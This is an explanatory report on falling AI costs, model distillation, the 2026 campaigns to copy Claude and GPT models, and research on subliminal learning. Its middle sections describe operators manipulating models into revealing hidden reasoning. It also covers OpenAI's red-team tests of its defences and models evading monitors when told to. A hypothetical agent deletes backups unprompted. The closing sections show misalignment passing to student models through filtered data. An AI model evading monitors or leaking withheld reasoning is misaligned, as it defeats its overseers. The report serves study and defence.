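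Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a particular task. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the highest effort setting, the drawing cost 89 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 63 cents with GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's tokens are 20% cheaper, so it must have used about 75% more of them. Two settings lower, the drawing cost 12 cents with the newer model and 18 cents with the older one. Sol's most expensive drawing cost 14 cents.

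An average score can also hide weaknesses. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). But on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, it scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it dropped 14 points on a question-answering test, where it more often left out key facts. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that early testers of the new models also complained of unproductive loops, tasks abandoned too early and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

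OpenAI has published prices, test scores and risk ratings for Sol, but its launch material does not explain how the company made the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Sol an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work" and has sections on coding, computer use, cybersecurity, safety and pricing, but none on training. Newsroom America, Artificial Analysis and Willison do not describe Sol as distilled either. OpenAI may have distilled Sol from Astra or trained it separately, and the prices and scores are compatible with both.

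The day before OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, it announced that it would not release the stronger GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. OpenAI could therefore have distilled GPT-6.1 Astra into GPT-6.1 Sol, but this is not evidence that it did. OpenAI's earlier statement that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train Luna is not evidence of distillation either, because an agent can write a model's training code without supplying the text the model learns from.

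### Why the price of a given ability falls

The best estimate of how quickly AI is getting cheaper comes from Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by an average of 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year. A summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives yearly falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

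In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold reduction.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cites earlier findings of a 24.5-fold annual fall on the mathematics test MATH-500 but only a 3.2-fold fall on AIME 2024. Roodman and Bye themselves warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect measure of what customers pay for useful work. A reader commented on their article that investors' money may also be holding prices below cost.

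Distillation is only one cause of the fall, and a rough calculation suggests how much room the others leave for it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made models about three times cheaper to run each year, after allowing for hardware and using only open models to limit the effects of competition. Dividing the total by these two figures gives

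13 / (1.49 × 3) ≈ 2.9

This leaves nearly a threefold annual fall unexplained. Some of it may reflect shrinking profit margins, and some may be an artefact of combining studies that used different models and tests. Most of distillation's effect would fall within the threefold gain from algorithms, along with the effects of better training data, better model designs and longer training of small models. None of these estimates isolates distillation's share.

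OpenAI emphasises two other causes. One is the software that runs the models. In an article on GPT-5.6's efficiency, OpenAI says its main aim for this software is to serve more tokens on the same hardware without making the answers worse. The other is shorter answers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and GPT-6.2 Astra went further. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that the newer model used 34.5% fewer output tokens on its legal tasks. Combined with the 20% price cut, that reduces the cost of output on those tasks to 52% of what it was (0.655 × 0.8), without any change in the model's size.

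### How long a flagship stays ahead

The interval between a flagship and a cheaper model of similar ability ranges from a few weeks to most of a year.

| Flagship | Cheaper model that caught up | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 9 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | about 2 months |

GPT-6.1 Sol had already come within two points of GPT-6 Astra by the end of September. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, from the previous series, at half the price. The 18 months between o3 and Luna are not comparable with these intervals, because other models reached the same score more cheaply in the meantime.

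Rival developers catch up almost as quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla estimates the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. These delays reflect the rivals' own research as well as anything they learned from others' models.

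### Fast copying and the funding of frontier models

A short lead makes it harder to justify spending billions on a new flagship. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a cheaper model matches it. A 12-month lead would earn $12 billion, twice the development cost, while a 4-month lead would lose $2 billion. Investors who expect the shorter lead may refuse to fund the model, leaving no new teacher for anyone to copy. A student made by the same company does less financial damage than a rival's, because the company keeps the student's profits.

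Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has meanwhile been growing 3.5-fold a year. It also argues that the lead of frontier models is so small that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage without improving its models or competing on other services. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% per quarter at first, and by 32% per quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology drive the price down. If so, much of the profit from a flagship model has to come in its first few months.

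The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also rapidly getting cheaper to run at any given level of ability. A frontier developer can therefore match a rival's price without selling at a loss, which helps it keep its customers. But lower running costs don't bring back the high price that would have repaid the cost of training.

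Dean addressed that problem more directly when asked how Google could justify further work on Pro if Flash would soon satisfy most users. He replied that people give better models harder tasks. A year earlier he had used Google's models for simple coding, and now he gave them much more complicated work. Mozilla's figures fit this account. Its report treats open and closed models as interchangeable for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but closed models were about four months ahead on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Companies can therefore charge a premium for flagship models on the hardest work even after cheap models have taken over the rest, provided enough customers have such work.

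Companies have so far kept spending more even as the price of AI has fallen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2026 figure includes the cost of serving a growing number of customers, so it does not directly measure investment in new flagships.

### Selling the right to distil

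A frontier developer could also charge other companies for using its model as a teacher. Ordinary prices don't reflect how valuable a model's text is for training. DeepSeek's dataset for the R1 students contained about 4.3 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, that much text would cost $172,000, assuming OpenAI sold the full reasoning and allowed its use for training. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

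A licence could cost much more and still be worth buying, because it could include things that ordinary customers do not get, such as the teacher's token probabilities, which would let the buyer use on-policy distillation. The developer could charge a fixed fee or a share of the student's sales, and could protect a new flagship's early profits by waiting a few months before licensing it.

Licensing a model for distillation raises at least two difficulties. A company that can copy a model without permission has less reason to pay, so the price of a licence depends on how well developers can prevent copying campaigns like those they reported in 2026. Buyers can also become sellers, and a licensed student with open weights could spread its teacher's abilities indirectly, like the public traces that Athanor's agents used. The developer would have to set a price that covered these later copies,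 or forbid them and find a way to enforce the ban.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has proposed that American companies do more distillation. When technology companies and national security experts called for action against Chinese firms that distil US models, Tan said "I would do nothing", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He suggested that there could be "an American distillation regime", in which US developers of open-weight models would learn from frontier models too. Start-ups, including those Y Combinator invests in, would benefit from cheaper models. Frontier developers would face more competitors and a shorter lead if distillation were free, but if they could charge for it, they would gain income from companies that currently have no lawful way to use their models as teachers.

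## The 2026 campaigns to copy Claude and GPT models

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. In 2026 both accused Chinese companies of doing so through networks of thousands of accounts. OpenAI calls this "adversarial distillation". Both have published figures on the number of requests, but nobody outside the accused companies knows how they used the answers, so the effect on those companies' models is much less well documented.

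### Anthropic's report of February 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner told the Senate in April that this report was the most detailed of the leading US companies' reports.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
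| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools |

Some of these requests did more than collect answers for a student model to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

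Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. The resellers spread requests over many accounts, replaced any that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying with other customers' traffic. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A single request from such a campaign can look like ordinary work, but Anthropic says it can recognize the pattern when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

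Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

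Anthropic's report describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also had a stake in the conclusion, since it used the report to argue for export controls on AI chips, which hold back its Chinese rivals. Reports from other companies make it more credible that such campaigns happen. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Washington security think tank CNAS, cites a Google report of a single campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning.

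### Alibaba, Kimi K3 and the July campaign

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, running from 22 April to 5 June. According to CyberScoop, the alleged attack involved 28.8 million interactions and 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is nearly twice as many interactions in six weeks as Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies together.

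The dispute became more political after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong new model, on 15 July. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had gone public only on 1 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and complained that US officials had given no evidence.

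Xian's reply is convincing about Fable 5, but it does not address the older Claude models, from which Anthropic says Moonshot had already collected 3.4 million exchanges. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, defends distillation more broadly, describing it as a widely accepted technique that US companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security.

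On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a separate operation against its own models. The operators wanted the models' reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated the models into reproducing it in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. It later fixed the flaw the operators had exploited.

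OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, though it was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details "for security reasons". This makes its attribution harder to assess than Anthropic's in February, because Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had. Some support comes from a paper by eight outside researchers, reported in The Stack's *Stolen valor*, which suggests that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from US models. The paper also implicates GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In September, three US security agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The advisory dates DeepSeek's activity to late 2024 or earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale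 AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The July campaign peaked after Kimi K3's release, so it can't have contributed much to that model, though it could help a successor. It was also tiny compared with Alibaba's, and many of its 16,000 prompts may have failed. It matters because of the kind of text the operators were trying to get.

### How much text the copiers collected

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo models, responded to Anthropic's February report within days in his newsletter, Interconnects. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax would then have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total, with MiniMax collecting most of them.

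That is a small amount of text for pretraining but a large amount for fine-tuning. It is 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model, but 35 to 93 times the size of the dataset used to train R1's student models to reason. Lambert concluded that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. His team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on only about 20 billion tokens.

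Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and said they were probably a small team's experiment. The count alone is not quite enough to support this, because at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion used to train the R1 students. However, many of DeepSeek's requests were for grades, which are short, and a flagship model has less to learn from such a dataset than the small R1 students did.

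*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) takes DeepSeek's low total as a sign that large-scale copying may matter less than US companies suggest, since DeepSeek is one of China's strongest developers yet made far fewer requests than Moonshot or MiniMax. But the comparison covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service. DeepSeek's total could be much higher if it was also copying from other US developers, as OpenAI and the security agencies maintain.

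Sokhansanj also objects to calling distillation theft, because the copier receives only answers that the model gives to any customer. He allowed that obtaining full hidden reasoning would be different, but wrote in July that there was no evidence anyone had done so. OpenAI's September report has since weakened that point. His main conclusion, which does not depend on it, is that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to near-frontier models, and that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should find out before Congress creates new rights over model outputs.

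### What a copied dataset cannot supply

Copiers cannot get a closed model's token probabilities, so they can only train off-policy on its text. Much of the best reasoning models' ability also comes from reinforcement learning. Interconnects notes that most of the computation in that stage goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's text cannot replace. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same case. Traces from a stronger model initially help the student solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to work, but R1-Zero learned to reason without them. In Beren's experience, building varied training tasks and reliable automatic graders is harder, and each company has to do that for itself.

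Beren adds that American companies buy similar data by paying experts in medicine, finance and science to write out their solutions, and that Chinese companies could do the same but use Claude mainly because it is cheaper. CNAS instead sees China's relatively undeveloped market for expert data as a sign that Chinese developers depend on copying.

The think tank also lists uses of a teacher model that the sceptics' argument partly overlooks. Besides writing answers and reasoning, a strong model can clean training data and grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a large codebase into a new programming language takes a capable model. In August, Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today* that Chinese developers could not afford to use a model like Fable 5 as a grader at the scale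 of reinforcement learning, and that it would not help them much anyway. He interpreted DeepSeek's grading requests as a small experiment or a way to get its own grader started.

CNAS also argues that the companies compete fiercely and have taken great trouble to copy US models, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the copying did not help them. That is a good reason to think it helps, but not that it helps a great deal, because a modest improvement would be enough to justify the expense. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current output price, 400 billion tokens would cost $16 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions.

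In his August article, Lambert says he thinks copying is most useful when a developer enters a field in which US models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of worked solutions. A long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follows. As developers spend more on those later stages, the share of a model's ability that comes from copied text shrinks. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, which agrees with the on-policy distillation experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues. Because of the timing, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, but he says it could help later models.

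### Putting a number on the benefit

Measuring the effect of the copied text directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that text. CNAS points out that no outside analyst has the model, its training data or the copied text, and that the two runs would be extremely expensive. Test scores cannot settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but either copying or a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills would produce that pattern.

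Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses public examples to try to estimate how much computation copying saves. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times more pretraining computation, and the savings were far larger in mathematics. Broader comparisons showed smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that copying lets a company approach frontier ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less, which is roughly the disadvantage many Chinese developers face.

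Neither Epoch AI nor Lambert converts the benefit into months, but a rough conversion is possible. The previous section gave growth rates of 3.5-fold a year for frontier training costs and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. Together they imply that the computation in frontier training runs grows about 5.2-fold a year, so

months gained = 12 × ln(saving) / ln(5.2)

A twofold saving in computation is equivalent to 5 months of frontier progress, a threefold saving to 8 months and a fivefold saving to 12 months. These figures are probably too high, because algorithms also improve, so the frontier advances further in a month than the growth in computation implies. The examples used to estimate the saving also lean towards skills that are easy to test and distil.

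Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four. If copying is worth a few months, the gap would be noticeably wider without it, but Chinese developers could still compete. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access to US models would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large technology firms, which have plenty of their own data.

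### Students trained on exact traces and on summaries

Like many US developers, OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a controlled experiment on how much more a copier would gain from the exact reasoning traces.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes how OpenAI trained two copies of one student model, the first on summaries of a teacher model's reasoning and the second on the full text. OpenAI then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. The table gives the two copies' percentage scores on two cybersecurity tests at the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws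 in software such as web browsers.

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Exact traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The results give both sides of the dispute some support. Reinforcement learning improved the student trained on summaries by 12 points on one test and 29 on the other. On each test, that was more than the gain from training on exact traces instead of summaries, which fits Lambert's and Beren's view. But after reinforcement learning, the student trained on exact traces was still 8 to 10 points ahead, and its lead on ExploitBench had grown. More reinforcement learning might or might not have closed the gap.

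The advantage also depended on how long the students could reason. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning (18.0% against 13.6%). The other student had probably learned to reason for longer and ran out of tokens.

There was no third student trained without a teacher, so these scores cannot show how much copying helps overall. They show how much a copier gains by getting past the summaries, as the operators of the July campaign were trying to do.

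### Defences

The Frontier Model Forum describes a model's reasoning as a prime target for copiers. Hiding the reasoning works only if the model cannot be tricked into revealing it, so OpenAI has added several other protections. It trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. Classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories, check requests for extraction attempts and outputs for leaked reasoning. The interface also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

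OpenAI tested these defences by having six AI models attack them. The attackers had only the information available to an outside user and could adapt their approach to the target's responses. The table gives their average success rates.

| Reasoning sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

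DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning traces to train the R1 students. At a success rate of 54%, collecting that many would take about 1.1 million attempts. At 0.9%, the better of an attacker's two options against GPT-6.2 Astra, it would take about 67 million attempts, more than twice the number of exchanges in the Alibaba campaign. A campaign of that size would be much easier to detect. The calculation assumes that real attackers do no better than the average of OpenAI's six, but a skilled team might well do better.

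OpenAI also looks for links between accounts so that it can ban whole networks at once. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. In a busy week, OpenAI may therefore ban as many accounts as Anthropic's February report covered in total.

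Because copiers move between companies, developers share the signs of copying they have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, and Johnson reports that OpenAI gave the Forum details of the July campaign because other companies' models had the same weakness. Developers still have blind spots because many customers reach Claude or GPT models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to pass users' requests and answers to model developers. CNAS warns that if a copier divides requests among several such services, each company may see only part of the pattern.

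Anthropic introduced its own two-stage classifier in October. 日本時事新聞 reports that the amount of reasoning extracted on Anthropic's platform fell to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of its previous level, while the system wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for wrongly blocked requests, so it is harder to judge whether it lowered attack rates without disrupting legitimate use. Claude Fable 5 also passes some requests to a weaker model, so copiers get less valuable text.

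Another approach is to let copiers collect a model's reasoning traces but alter the traces so that student models learn less from them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of doing this. The alterations have to be hard to notice, or copiers will discard the affected text, and the security agencies' advisory reports that some copiers already check whether a provider has changed its model's behaviour to thwart them. As the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* indicates, such defences are also vulnerable to reinforcement learning, which serious copiers use anyway.

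### What users and researchers lose

These defences also cause problems for honest customers. Developers of AI agents often shorten a long conversation by replacing its earlier parts with a summary. With GPT-6.2, any such change makes OpenAI's software discard the reasoning that came after the replaced part. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI's own tool for shortening conversations avoids this problem.

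The loss of visible reasoning is more serious for oversight. OpenAI monitors its own agents by reading their reasoning, which can reveal that an agent is doing something unsafe or against the user's wishes. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that customers need to do the same, and that they pay for the reasoning tokens anyway. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space decides that the backups are unnecessary and deletes them. A log of its actions would show the deletion only afterwards, but its reasoning might have shown the plan in time to stop it. A summary of the reasoning might leave the plan out, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

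Reasoning traces are an imperfect guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitors when testers told them to. That makes the traces less useful, but it also makes it more important for people outside OpenAI to check its conclusions. They currently have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the traces contain. According to Interconnects, Google's Gemini models used to show their full reasoning, and researchers built on it until Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Researchers can still study open-weight models, but those results may not apply to Claude or GPT. Altered traces would be worse for research than hidden ones, because a researcher could mistake the alterations for the model's real reasoning.

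Developers can protect their models from copying without hiding the reasoning from everyone. A copier on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 project needs hundreds of thousands of traces, while an auditor investigating an incident may need only a few dozen. Developers could show vetted researchers a strictly limited number of full traces, or let customers run their own monitoring programs inside the developer's systems and receive only the warnings. The limits would have to be tighter for fields such as cybersecurity, where a model might learn a dangerous skill from a small number of traces.

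## Subliminal learning, or traits passed on through harmless-looking data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) showed that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from text that doesn't mention them. The students in the study picked up a preference for owls, or a tendency to recommend violence, from text that mentioned neither. A developer who reads the teacher's text and removes anything the student should not learn can therefore still pass on unwanted traits. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. Other researchers have since found the effect in ordinary answers and in AI agents, and they disagree about how it works.

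### Number sequences from a teacher that loves owls

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Cloud and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers. In a typical example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the list is 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and the teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on.
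3. A program threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the owl instructions.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

GPT-4.1 nano chose owls 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Results were similar for other animals and for favourite trees. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instructions showed no such change. In another control, Cloud and colleagues put the numbers into the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them. The preference did not appear, so the model was apparently not decoding a message.

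The same method passed on misalignment, or behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended. The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers, including advice to commit murder, to nearly 10% of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and the control students gave them less than 1% of the time.

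Two other versions of the experiment were closer to commercial distillation. In one, teacher models that favoured a particular animal wrote short Python programs, and the preference passed to the students even after another model had removed programs with subtle references to the animal. In the other, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning, but the students still became misaligned. DeepSeek's filter for the R1 traces, which checked answers and readability, would not have caught this.

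### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the only different models that passed traits to each other. An OpenAI developer told the researchers that these two models had started from the same parameters.

They also proved a theorem that explains why this matters. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step that strengthens some trait. Suppose the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, and if the two overlap at all, the student acquires a little of the trait.

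The proof is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ_T be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the matrix of slopes, which gives the change in each output per unit change in each parameter. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. With a step size of η, the student's training step is

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

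and its overlap with the teacher's step is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative. The teacher's step went in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so any small enough step that has a positive component in that direction also strengthens the trait.

A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Its preference for owls is *a* + *b*, and the number it outputs is 2*a* − *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both parameters by 0.1, which also raises its number by 0.1. The student is trained only on that number. With a step size of 0.1, training changes the student's *a* by +0.02 and *b* by −0.01 to bring its number closer to the teacher's, and this raises its preference for owls by 0.01. If a different model's preference for owls were *b* − *a*, the same parameter changes would lower it by 0.03.

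The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match its three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

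A trait can build up through many very small changes to the student. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, 78% of the student's training steps overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

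### What the student picks up

The theorem does not describe what changes inside a language model, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The researchers calculated the vector for cats by comparing the teacher's activations under "You love cats" with those under neutral instructions. When they removed this vector but kept the instructions, the teacher's number sequences passed on almost none of the preference for cats. Adding the vector without the instructions was enough to pass it on.

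Training on the sequences gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the effect. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change what Qwen2.5 said about its favourite animal, and Qwen2.5 students did not learn those preferences from numbers either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that students also copy finer details of the teacher's activations, so a single vector probably does not explain the whole effect.

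The part of the text that carries the signal seems to vary. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across answers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that order matters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that matched them only in how often each number appeared. The random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B.

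Researchers have also disputed whether the effect would occur in large-scale training. Most of the experiments with open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and absent when they trained all the model's parameters. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each size, and found the effect strongest at the smallest size and steadily weaker at larger ones. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA chose cats 87% of the time, and a student with all its parameters trained chose them 3% of the time.

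But full training did pass on the preference when Feng and colleagues used far more data, and Tang and colleagues also produced the effect when they fully trained Pythia-160M. A company that distils with hundreds of thousands of examples cannot assume that avoiding LoRA makes it safe.

### Different base models

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student models have to share for a trait to pass between them. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered numbers, and counted the runs in which a student showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control student did. For those runs, the last column gives the median increase, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal.

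| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia-160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B) | 14% | 2.5 |

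A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The figures for different starting models may even be somewhat high, because the strongest cases among the Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

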